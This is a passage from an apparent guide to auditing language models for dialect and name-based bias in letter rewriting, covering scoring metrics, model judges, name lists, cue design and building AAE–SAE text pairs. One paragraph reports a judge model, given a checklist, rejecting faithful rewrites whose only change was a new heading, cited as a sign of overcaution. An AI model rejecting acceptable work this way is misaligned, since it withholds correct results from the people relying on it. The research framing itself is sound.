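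$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The two-number embeddings $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ have a cosine similarity of $(12+12)/(5\times5) = 0.96$, and the same calculation works for real embeddings, which usually have hundreds of numbers. An auditor can use this score to compare each rewrite with its draft, which tests whether the rewrite kept the draft's meaning, or to compare the two rewrites with each other, which tests whether the outputs match.

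A similarity score means little without reference points. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a study of how language models process dialects, provides some. Tweets in AAE had an average similarity of 0.92 to human rewrites in SAE, while unrelated documents scored 0.41. However, SAE tweets with random letters inserted scored 0.95 against the originals, so inserting typos lowered the score less than changing the dialect did. The embedding may reflect form as well as meaning, or the people who rewrote the tweets may have changed the meaning a little.

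A rewrite can also score high on similarity while changing the style a lot. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three leading models rewrite 300 personal stories. Average similarity to the originals was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Yet when the models were simply asked to improve the stories, all 13 measures of style shifted significantly in every model.

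Researchers have therefore trained separate embeddings to recognise authors by their style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, used one in an experiment with 81 people who edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows. The embedding still placed the edited drafts closer to AI writing than to the participants' own, but participants felt the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unassisted writing did. A style score can detect traces of AI writing that writers don't mind, so it can't replace asking them whether a rewrite sounds like them.

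Readability formulas are cheaper still. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates the years of American schooling that a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"We don't have any pets" has five words and six syllables and gets a readability grade of 0.52. "We don't have no pets" has five words and five syllables and gets −1.84. The sentences are equally easy to read, but the extra syllable in "any" raises the grade by more than two school years. The effect shrinks in longer texts, but a readability gap between an SAE and an AAE text may still come from small differences like this.

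An auditor can score formality by counting features of casual writing, as van Nuenen did with contractions and first-person pronouns. The tenant's SAE draft has two contractions in 39 words, or 5.1 per hundred, and the formal letter has none. These counts don't measure courtesy, since a sentence like "You are required to reply by Friday" is formal but rude.

### Scoring how a letter describes people

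Some biases appear in how a letter describes someone. Agentic words, such as "confident" and "independent", present a person as capable and in charge, while communal words, such as "friendly" and "considerate", present a person as pleasant to others. An auditor can subtract the number of communal words from the number of agentic ones and divide by the length of the text. If a 40-word letter signed by a man describes him as "confident" and "independent", it scores $2/40$, or 5 per hundred words. If the matching 40-word letter signed by a woman describes her as "friendly" and "considerate", it scores −5, and the gap is 10.

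Word counts ignore context. "I hope the flat is warm" would count as communal if "warm" is on the list, and "I am not confident about the heating" would count as agentic if "confident" is. The Maple Street message doesn't describe the tenant's character, so its rewrites will only show a gap if the model adds a description. This score is more useful for reference letters and summaries of job applications, which contain more description of the person.

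To check claims, the auditor has to read both the original and the rewrite. The tenant's message contains five claims: the enquiry is about the two-bedroom on Maple Street, the sister is moving in, she usually works until six, they can only come in the evening, and they have no pets. Suppose a rewrite leaves out the working hours and adds that both women have full-time jobs. It has dropped one of the five original claims (20%), and one of its own five claims is new (20%). The auditor should separately count claims that were altered, such as when "usually" becomes "always".

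These percentages weight every claim equally, although an invented job could get the tenant into more trouble than a missing working hour. The invented job might also help her persuade the landlord, so a persuasiveness score would reward it. People may disagree about how to divide a text into claims, so the auditor should settle the list for each base text before looking at any rewrites.

Altered gender is a special case of an altered claim. The model can invent a gender, as when a draft mentions "my roommate" without a pronoun and the rewrite says "he", or change the writer's choice, as when "they" becomes "she". The score is the share of rewrites that alter gender, counting only those where this could happen. If it happens in 6 of 200 rewrites of drafts signed with a woman's name and in 2 of 200 signed with a man's, the rates are 3% and 1%. The auditor should also record which gender the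 model supplied, because a model could have equal rates for both groups and still make every engineer a man and every nurse a woman. Searching only for pronouns will miss gendered nouns such as "landlady" and "gentleman".

### Signed and absolute differences

Opposite differences cancel in the gap, so an auditor may also want to average the absolute differences. If four pairs differ by +2, −2, +1 and −1 points, the gap is zero, but the average absolute difference is 1.5. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of average for this reason in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They express the signed average as Cohen's $d$, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which makes results on different scales comparable.

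The absolute average shows whether the cue changes individual letters at all, even if neither group does worse overall. But it can't be negative, so random variation alone pushes it above zero. Kondapally and colleagues treat any absolute gap above zero as evidence of bias. They reduced the randomness by taking the most common of five answers, but an auditor should also compare the absolute gap with the noise floor.

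### Models as judges

Politeness, usefulness and faithfulness to the draft are hard to compute with a formula, so auditors often use a language model to score them. A model can score thousands of letters in an afternoon, but if dialect affects its scores, it will add its own bias to the gap the audit measures.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on 35 short texts, each in an SAE and an AAE version with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. On average, they called the AAE versions professional in tone 77 percentage points less often than the SAE versions and attributed them to an educated speaker 69 points less often. Both differences were in the same direction for every model. All 19 also identified anger in the AAE versions more often, by an average of 15 points.

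The result on professional tone is open to interpretation, because many people use "professional" to mean SAE, and a model that answers "no" may be correctly predicting an employer's reaction. The result on anger is harder to excuse, since the content was identical. But Törnberg used few texts and wrote AAE features into them systematically, which may have made the dialect denser than in most real messages. Google's Gemini models also left 20 to 25% of the questions unanswered, mostly those about negative traits.

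Names had much weaker effects in the same study. For example, the rate of yes answers on self-discipline was 6 points lower for texts with Black names. In the signature test, an auditor can avoid even this smaller effect by deleting the signature before the judge sees the letter. The auditor can't delete dialect, because it is part of the text.

Showing a judge both texts at once increases its dialect bias. Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, first one tweet at a time and then side by side. The models favoured SAE both ways, but more strongly side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. To limit this bias, an auditor should have the judge score each rewrite in a separate conversation.

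The same problem arises earlier, in the reward models used to train chatbots. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, then use it to score a chatbot's answers so that the chatbot learns to give higher-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models. They predicted human preferences about 4 percentage points less accurately on texts that software had translated into AAE than on the SAE originals, and all 17 gave the AAE versions lower scores. They also gave higher scores to SAE replies when the prompt was in AAE, which could teach a chatbot to answer everyone in SAE.

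However, the preference largely disappeared on 2,365 human-written pairs, where six reward models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant difference. Clumsy translation may partly explain the low scores for the software's AAE. The human pairs were also an imperfect test, because most were tweets that didn't answer any prompt. Elle's results are also mixed. Ten reward models scored the same reasoning problems, with the same correct answers, in both dialects. On average they leaned slightly towards SAE for problems about algorithms and slightly towards AAE for problems about logic and planning. Because a judge's dialect bias varies with the kind of text, an auditor has to measure it on the kind being audited and can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every AAE text.

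One possible cause is that models favour text they can predict easily. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that judges prefer their own writing and, more generally, text with low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each next word. Elle found that nine models predicted AAE less well than matching SAE, with a gap equivalent to about 1.75 times the perplexity. Neither paper tests whether this gap explains the lower scores of AAE texts. Judges' preference for their own writing is still a reason to choose a judge from a different developer than the model under audit.

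How much a judge's dialect bias matters depends on what the judge reads. If it sees only the two rewrites, and both are in SAE, it has no dialect to react to. But to check whether a rewrite kept the meaning, it also needs the draft, and one of the drafts is in AAE. A judge that doesn't understand habitual *be* may approve "she is at work until six" as a rewrite of "she be at work until six", which means that she is usually at work until six.

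### Whether judges catch small changes of meaning

Judges miss changes of meaning in SAE too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one error in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each altered passage kept the meaning of the original. They saw a bare version, in which only the planted words differed, and a rewritten version, in which a separate copy of Gemma, one of the judges, had reworded everything except the altered sentence. They also judged the same rewrites using a checklist that covered every factual claim, qualification, negation and statement of frequency.

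The judges should have rejected every passage, but they approved these shares:

| Judge | Bare error | Error inside a rewrite | Same rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

This is a serious problem for audits of rewriting, where almost every error is in reworded text. The judges sometimes identified an error and approved the rewrite anyway. DeepSeek approved one while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", even though the judges' checklist counted such shifts as errors.

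The checklist's benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. Of 24 sampled rewrites, 20 contained another possible change of meaning, so a judge with the checklist may have rejected a passage for a reason other than the planted error. Kaliutau also included no faithful full rewrites, and a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on the planted errors. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was a new heading, which hints at such overcaution.

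An auditor can adapt the test to the landlord's letter. The auditor takes rewrites that a person has checked, changes "until six" to "until seven" or "usually" to "always" in half of them, and gives them all to the judge with the original drafts. The auditor then counts how many of the altered letters the judge accepts and how many of the unaltered ones it rejects. Doing this with both SAE and AAE drafts also shows whether the judge is worse at checking rewrites from one dialect. If it misses more errors in rewrites of AAE drafts, the audit will make the model look fairer than it is.

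### Human raters

People who speak the dialect can check what a model judge may not understand. Navneet and colleagues had no such raters and relied partly on a language model to confirm that markers had survived. The model agreed with their automatic counts 89% of the time, but both methods could overlook the same loss of meaning. Eloundou and colleagues compared their model judge with people and found close agreement on gender stereotypes but weaker agreement on racial ones. A judge that is reliable for one cue therefore still needs checking for another.

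Sandoval and colleagues' study is a model for recruiting and blinding raters. They asked 228 Black Americans familiar with AAE to rate whether passages were coherent, contained AAE features or seemed to mock Black speech. The raters didn't know whether a person or a model had written each passage. In a rewriting audit, raters shouldn't know which name or dialect the draft had, and no rater should see both rewrites from the same base text. If AAE grammar remains in a rewrite, raters will recognise it, so the blinding is only partial.

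The right raters depend on the question. AAE speakers can judge whether "usually" captures the habitual *be* and whether a letter still sounds like its writer. The auditor needs landlords to judge how a landlord will react, since AAE speakers are not necessarily the best judges of that. Landlords may mark down a letter for its dialect, and the auditor wants to measure that prejudice too because the tenant will face it. Averaging the two groups' scores would measure neither the letter's faithfulness nor its chances of persuading a landlord.

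## Signalling gender and ethnicity with names and other cues

After deciding how to score rewrites, an auditor makes the pairs, starting with those for the signature test. This is difficult because a name signals more than gender or ethnicity, and two signs of the same ethnicity can shift a model's rewrites in different directions.

### Where to put the identity

The message about Maple Street doesn't reveal who wrote it. An auditor can supply an identity in at least five ways:

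| Cue | Example | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | "Thanks, Lakisha Washington" at the end of the draft | The model can edit or delete it |
| Stored memory | A note to the model that the user's name is Lakisha Washington | The model may add a signature to the letter |
| Pronouns | "Lakisha Washington (she/her)" | Stating pronouns may suggest age or politics |
| Affiliation | "I belong to a society for Black engineers" | The landlord learns the tenant's profession |
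| Explicit statement | A note to the model that the user is a Black woman | The model may become more guarded |

Putting the name in a sign-off resembles what happens when someone pastes in a finished email. The sign-off is part of the text that the model edits, so the auditor should remove it from both rewrites before counting edits. Putting the name in stored memory, the facts that a chatbot keeps about a user between conversations, leaves the draft unchanged. With either method, the identity details have to agree. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, an audit of AI résumé screening, Webster (2025) changed the email address to match each name. If Emily's address stayed in a letter signed by Lakisha, the model would receive conflicting cues.

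Pronouns are awkward to add because the tenant writes in the first person. The only "she" in the message refers to the sister, and changing "my sister" to "my brother" would change who is moving in without signalling the writer's gender. The auditor therefore has to put the tenant's pronouns after the signature or in stored memory.

An affiliation adds a fact to one letter, so the other needs a comparable one. A society for Black engineers and a university alumni network, for example, differ in more than their members' ethnicity. An explicit statement of ethnicity avoids this problem and is unambiguous, but few tenants would write one to a landlord. Developers also train models to respond carefully when ethnicity comes up. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, suggest that an explicit label may therefore trigger a guarded answer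 where a name would not. They tested names and labels with four models that assessed patients' pain, and neither produced a group difference that survived correction for multiple comparisons. Their results don't show that labels hide a bias, though labels could still do so in another task.

A copy with no cue also helps, such as the one Webster made by replacing the name with "Name Redacted". If Lakisha's letter scores lower than Emily's, this copy shows whether the model did worse for Lakisha or better for Emily. But a copy with no cue isn't necessarily neutral. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race from prompts with no cue, two of the three guessed white almost every time.

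### Choosing the names

The first step is to choose names that people have already rated, because others may not share a researcher's idea of which names sound Black. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 experiments that had sent letters or applications under different names. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. He asked 7,881 people in the United States which race or ethnicity they associated with names from New York birth records.

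The names DaQuan and Jabari show why ethnicity is hard to separate from class. About 92% of the New York children with either name had Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Respondents generally recognised Black names more easily when less educated mothers favoured them. They identified names in the lowest quarter for mothers' education as Black 91.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those in the highest quarter.

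The measured gap depends on how often the model recognises the names. Suppose a model writes a letter one point worse whenever it treats the writer as Black, recognises names as often as Gaddis's respondents did, and never mistakes a white name for a Black one. The easily recognised names would then produce a gap of 0.92 points and the others a gap of 0.60, although the model's bias is the same.

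Surnames also affect whether readers perceive a name as Black. Respondents identified Black first names as Black 75% of the time when no surname was given. The rate rose to 82.5% with a surname common among Black Americans, such as Washington, and fell to 66.5% with a typically white one, such as Meyer. An auditor should therefore choose first names and surnames together.

The next step is to check what else the names suggest. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides 44,170 ratings of 600 full names for perceived race, income, education and citizenship. No name conveyed its intended group to every respondent. The highest rates were 89% among Black names, for Lakisha Jackson, and 93% among white names, for Thomas Wagner. Respondents associated Black and Hispanic names with lower incomes and less education than white names,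 and were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from names, but people clearly can when a survey asks them to.

In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics. They found that the ratings varied widely among names that suggested the same race and gender.

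An auditor can reduce these differences by matching each Black name with a white name that people rate as similar in income, education and likely citizenship. But the Black names that suggest a middle-class background tend to be those that people least often recognise as Black, so matching on class can weaken the cue to ethnicity. Crabtree and colleagues advise researchers to decide first whether they want to hold such impressions constant or let them vary as they do in life. An auditor with the budget could test both matched and unmatched lists and report the results separately.

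Names can also differ in ways that ratings don't cover but that could affect a language model. Barbara suggests an older tenant than Chloe does, so the auditor should compare when each name was popular, which American birth records show. The names should also be about equally common. A model reads text in tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and a rare name may take three tokens where a common one takes one. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the number of tokens can itself change a model's output. Models divide text differently, so the auditor has to count tokens separately for each model.

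Each group needs many names. If each had only one, a gap between Lakisha and Emily could come from a peculiarity of either name. The number of names also limits how precisely an audit can estimate a group's gap. Young and Matthews used two names per group in their test of name cues, Webster used six per ethnic group, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for every combination of gender and ethnicity. Webster also used the same names on all three of his résumés. Doing the same in the landlord audit would prevent Lakisha's name from appearing on all the heating complaints and Emily's on all the friendly enquiries.

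Finally, the auditor can check whether the model infers the intended identity from the cue. Webster asked every model he tested to infer gender and ethnicity from the names he used, and all of them answered as he intended. But when Tonneau and colleagues put a Black first name in stored memory, followed it with a question and allowed "unknown" as an answer, GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in only 9 to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, and LLaMA-3.1 8B in 5 to 11%. Webster's names included surnames and he asked about the names themselves, which probably made the task easier. The check is most informative when the name is placed exactly where it will appear in the audit.

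Lists of this kind describe how Americans perceive names on average, and anyone who uses them to classify real people will get some wrong. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) reviews these errors and the harm they can do, mainly as a warning to people who label data about real individuals. A wrong guess can't harm an invented tenant, but it still weakens the audit.

### One group, four cues

Many audits use a single cue and treat the result as a finding about the group. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether this is justified. They signalled the user's ethnicity or gender in 14,440 requests for health, salary and legal advice, using a first name, an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", or a group member's earlier conversation with a chatbot. For ethnicity, they also translated the requests into AAE. This produced 14.8 million prompts, most of which used names, because each request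 had 600 named versions but only one in AAE.

For each request $i$, they measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the answer it gave without a cue:

$$d_i^{\text{cue}} = y_i^{\text{cue}} - y_i^{\text{none}}$$

They then calculated the correlation between the shifts that two cues produced. A correlation of 1 means that both cues moved the answers to the same requests in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns had no linear relationship. These are the averages across tasks and models:

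| Cues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same group | 0.99 |
| Two collections of past conversations for the same group | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements for the same group | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues for the same group | 0.70 |
| AAE and other cues for Black users | 0.49 |
| Black names and white names | 0.99 |

The agreement between lists of names does not show that names are a dependable cue to ethnicity, because Black and white names agreed with each other just as closely. Most of the shift must have come from something the names shared, perhaps the mere presence of a name in memory. Format may also explain part of the low figure for AAE. Names and explicit statements both appeared in a memory line before an unchanged question, whereas the translation into AAE changed the question and added no memory line.

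The choice of cue also changed which group got better outcomes. Tonneau and colleagues compared outcomes for Black and white users in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same happened for gender in eight of the nine combinations. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, some cues made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely.

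They used the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference, and a single cue gave the opposite direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. They conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. This assumes that the majority direction is correct. AAE differed from it in six of the nine combinations, but a model may treat AAE speakers differently from people with Black names, in which case neither result is wrong.

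Cues differ in how strongly they suggest a group. LLaMA and GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in over 99% of prompts that stated it, but in under 2% of prompts that included a past conversation. Cues also differ in what else they suggest. One conversation meant to signal a Black man was about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power, which might also suggest that he owned an expensive car. In seven of the nine combinations, the race the model inferred helped predict its answer, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the race the researchers meant to signal.

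A single cue can't stand for a group because the group's members don't all share it. Gaddis reports that only 19% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name more common among Black than white families. A gap found with letters signed "Lakisha" may be weak evidence of how a model treats letters from a Black tenant called Ashley, or from one who leaves out "is" and "are". Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really give, and reporting the result for each cue and the range across them instead of one pooled figure. They also cite two other 2026 studies of open-ended answers in which the results also depended on the cue.

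### When several cues change at once

An auditor can make a stronger cue by combining a name with pronouns and a description. Keita and colleagues did this with 2,484 anonymous résumés, making twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. One version might belong to "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and another to "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

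Five models estimated a salary, acting first as a regular recruiter and then as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82% higher for the men's versions than for the women's. The gap may be a response to gender, but it may also reflect the jobs described, since a model might expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager whatever the name on the résumé.

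To separate the two explanations, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and crossed the cues. Some versions now had a man's name, title and pronouns with the descriptions written for women, and others had the reverse. If $S_{hd}$ is the average salary estimate for header $h$ and descriptions $d$, each male ($m$) or female ($f$), the two effects are

$$\text{header} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{mm}-S_{fm}) + (S_{mf}-S_{ff})\right]$$

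$$\text{descriptions} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{mm}-S_{mf}) + (S_{fm}-S_{ff})\right]$$

They add up to $S_{mm}-S_{ff}$, the gap between the original versions. For the regular recruiter, the results were as follows, as percentages of the average salary for the original women's versions:

| Model | Header | Descriptions | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
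| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |

The descriptions raised men's estimates in every model, both here and when the models acted as the senior expert. The header had a significant effect in three models here, but only in Llama in the senior-expert role. Where the effect was significant, the header accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

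GPT-4o-mini's results show how a bundle of cues can mislead an auditor. As the regular recruiter, the model estimated $899 more for the men's versions across all 2,484 résumés. In the crossed experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the man's header ran from −$690 to +$20, so the name, title and pronouns probably gave men little or no advantage. An auditor with only the $899 figure might have concluded that the model favours men.

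The risk is greater in rewriting, where the model can copy the cue into its output. Keita and colleagues also asked for short hiring recommendations and counted words that expressed warmth. When Mistral was given the role of regular recruiter, its share of such words was 5.3 percentage points lower with the male descriptions than with the female ones. The difference fell to 2.1 points when the researchers ignored adjectives that they had put into only the male or only the female descriptions. If an auditor's draft described Emily as "considerate" and Greg as "decisive", a warmer letter for Emily might only show that the model had preserved the draft.

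In the résumé header, "Mrs." conveyed marital status as well as gender, and using it instead of "Ms." affected GPT-3.5's salary estimates. The résumés signalled ethnicity with a clause about affiliations and, for some groups, languages, so a difference between ethnic groups could come from the activities mentioned in that clause. In a check on 504 versions, four models identified the intended ethnicity of Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic candidates at least 98.5% of the time, but that of white candidates only 8% of the time, mostly because the models answered that they couldn't tell. The comparison with white candidates was therefore closer to a comparison with candidates of unstated ethnicity.

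The wording of a request can also draw a model's attention to a cue. When the researchers told the models to estimate the salary from the name only, but still showed them the whole résumé, the gender gap grew in eight of the ten combinations. They treat this as a stress test because the instruction encourages a model to rely on the name. An auditor's instruction shouldn't mention names, because a tenant asking for a more professional letter wouldn't mention them.

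### Whether ethnicity can be switched

Better name lists and crossed designs can separate some cues from others, but some philosophers and legal scholars object that ethnicity can't be separated in this way even in principle. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes audit studies as widely considered a gold standard for detecting discrimination. It finds that these studies, American law and tests of algorithmic fairness share the causal idea that discrimination occurs when someone would have been treated better had they belonged to another group and been otherwise the same.

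Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that "otherwise the same" has no clear meaning for race. In her view, race is a social category created by slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs and housing, so it shapes how people interpret a person's other characteristics. Suppose an experimenter gives a Black and a white applicant the same high-school diploma. An employer who knows that segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools may read the two diplomas differently. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school wouldn't solve the problem, because the employer might then make assumptions about how the applicant got in. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no experiment measures the effect of race alone, because no such effect exists.

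The same could happen with the letter about Maple Street. On reading "My sister is moving in with me", a reader might picture two young professionals if the letter has one name on it and an overcrowded flat if it has another.

Kohler-Hausmann still calls audit studies important and valuable. In her view, people recognise the results as discrimination because they come to the measurement already holding moral views about how the groups ought to be treated, given the history that created those groups.

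Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, also reject the idea of race as a single fixed trait. They treat it as a collection of elements, some of which an experimenter can change. A name would be one such element. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this assumes the other elements keep their effects when one changes. That assumption may fail if the meaning of race depends on how the elements fit together.

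Another solution is to study what the decision-maker believes. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying perceived race instead of actual race, because an experimenter can change perceptions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers who study causation. This approach suits a landlord on the telephone better than a language model such as OLMo, whose advice changed in response to AAE even though it never identified the user as Black when asked.

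Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, offers a reply that fits the paired audit more closely. He takes up Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. She argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss what makes someone a Royal. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good test of whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently. This changes the signal but not the person's status. Similarly, a résumé experiment changes a name that normally indicates race, without needing to change anyone's race.

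This reply supports only the claim that the model edited the same message differently when the signature was Lakisha Washington. To call the difference racial discrimination, the auditor also needs to show that the name signals race and that the difference doesn't come from something else the name suggests. Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns the second requirement. If people associate Black names with lower incomes because of the history that made race matter, class may be part of what the name conveys about race rather than a separate influence to remove.

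*Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often fail for race. An auditor can do that and still measure responses to names, but has to decide whether to match the names on perceived class. Matched names test for a response to ethnicity beyond what class explains. Unmatched names come closer to testing what tenants called Lakisha and Emily would receive, including any penalty for seeming poor.

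## Writing the same message in two dialects

Unlike the signature test, the dialect test needs a second version of the message itself, and writing one can introduce translation drift. The likely errors depend on whether the base text is in AAE or SAE and on who or what converts it.

### Translating texts by AAE speakers

An auditor can collect existing texts by AAE speakers and have people translate them into SAE. This gives the most realistic AAE, because nobody wrote it for an experiment. Deas and colleagues drew on tweets, Reddit, interviews, focus groups and hip-hop lyrics. They paid their four translators, all students, between $18 and $27 an hour, and told them to keep profanity and avoid unnecessary changes. The translators could mark a text as having no reasonable counterpart, which reduced 372 texts to 346 pairs.

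*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* describes a method that needs less human work. GPT-4o translated 350 Wikipedia passages from seven dialects into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected each one. The check matters because models misread dialects. Deas and colleagues gave ChatGPT the AAE line "been wilding since a juvi", which a human translator had rendered as "since I was a juvenile". ChatGPT wrote about reckless behaviour since "my time in juvenile detention", an error that would wrongly suggest a criminal record if it appeared in a tenant's letter to a landlord.

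The main drawback of existing texts is that they seldom suit the task. For example, a collection of tweets and lyrics contains few requests to view a flat, so someone auditing how an AI rewrites letters to landlords would have to ask dialect speakers to write some.

### The paired tweets

Groenwold, Ou and colleagues created a widely used set of pairs to test GPT-2, an early language model, in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020). They selected tweets that a statistical model rated at least 99.9% likely to be in AAE. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk translated the tweets into SAE, which produced 2,019 pairs. Hofmann and colleagues used these tweets in their matched-guise study, which first appeared as *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), and Kondapally and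 colleagues used them in 2026.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) argues that these pairs don't isolate dialect. The instructions told workers to replace acronyms such as "lol" with full phrases, correct the punctuation and delete emoticons. These changes make the SAE tweet more formal, but none concerns the grammar of AAE. Some workers also removed contractions, or swear words they had been told to keep. One turned the slang word "swerve" into "I would request you that you stop". In over 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more common swear words than its translation.

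If a model rates the AAE author lower, the swearing may therefore be the cause. Harvey and colleagues show that this is possible, but not how much of the earlier results it explains. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since Törnberg found large differences using pairs with identical content. Such a mismatch between drafts would be more serious in an audit of rewriting. If the auditor asks for a more professional message and one draft is already more formal, formality affects both the input and the score.

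Groenwold and colleagues checked whether their pairs matched. Native AAE speakers judged that the two versions had the same intent in 90% of a sample of 156 pairs, and people who switch between AAE and SAE judged that they did in 95%. The versions were also similar in length, averaging 21 words in AAE and 22 in SAE. Neither check would have revealed the difference in formality between the versions.

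### Having speakers convert SAE texts

An auditor who starts with SAE text can choose its subject. For *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning in their dialect, producing a dataset called ReDial. The speakers had to preserve numbers, names and code, and the software blocked copying and pasting to discourage them from using AI. They checked one another's work for naturalness, and people who didn't speak AAE checked that the essential information had survived. GPT-4o then flagged possible errors for people to inspect.

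Having speakers of African American English (AAE) rewrite prompts is expensive, especially for programming problems, which needed speakers with a background in computer science. Their AAE is probably more natural than what software would produce, but they were still performing their dialect on request. They were also allowed to add fillers. A programming problem that began "Check if in given list of numbers" became "Aight, Listen. Say you got a list of numbers yeah?", which is chattier as well as in a different dialect. One AAE maths problem also contains a typo unrelated to the dialect, "tehn" for "then".

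An auditor could give AAE speakers the SAE message about Maple Street and ask them to change its grammar but add no greetings, fillers or slang. The two messages would then have fewer differences besides grammar, but the AAE version would be less like what some of the speakers would otherwise have written.

### Converting by rule

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) automates the conversion for 189 grammatical features and 50 varieties of English. The program analyses the grammar of an SAE sentence and applies rules, such as one that drops "is". It takes each dialect's features from the eWAVE atlas and always applies those listed as obligatory, but applies those of middling frequency 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time. If the three AAE features in the landlord message each had a 60% chance, all three would appear in only $0.6^3 \approx 22\%$ of conversions.

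Once the software is running, generating another thousand pairs takes almost no work. The auditor can also switch on one rule at a time, for example to test the effect of a missing "is". But the program changes grammar and not vocabulary, and its rules come from linguists' records of speech, which may not match how people write. It may also miss how features work together. For example, a speaker changing "she is usually at work" to "she be at work" drops "usually" because *be* already expresses it. A rule that only replaced the verb would produce "she be usually at work".

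To check the rules, 72 speakers of ten varieties judged about 19,000 pairs of sentences. Each of the 92 rules tested was right more than 81% of the time, and 55 were always right. But errors accumulate when the software applies several rules to one text. Speakers accepted 82.7% of converted questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, where the software makes more changes. Only one of the 72 spoke urban AAE, so the check provides little evidence about the dialect that most audits use.

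Overdoing the dialect can exaggerate a gap. BERT, an older language model, scored 77.2 on a set of questions in Standard American English (SAE), 72.3 on Indian English versions that speakers had corrected, and 70.8 on the software's uncorrected versions. The drop from the SAE score was about 30% larger with the uncorrected versions than with the corrected ones.

### Converting with a language model

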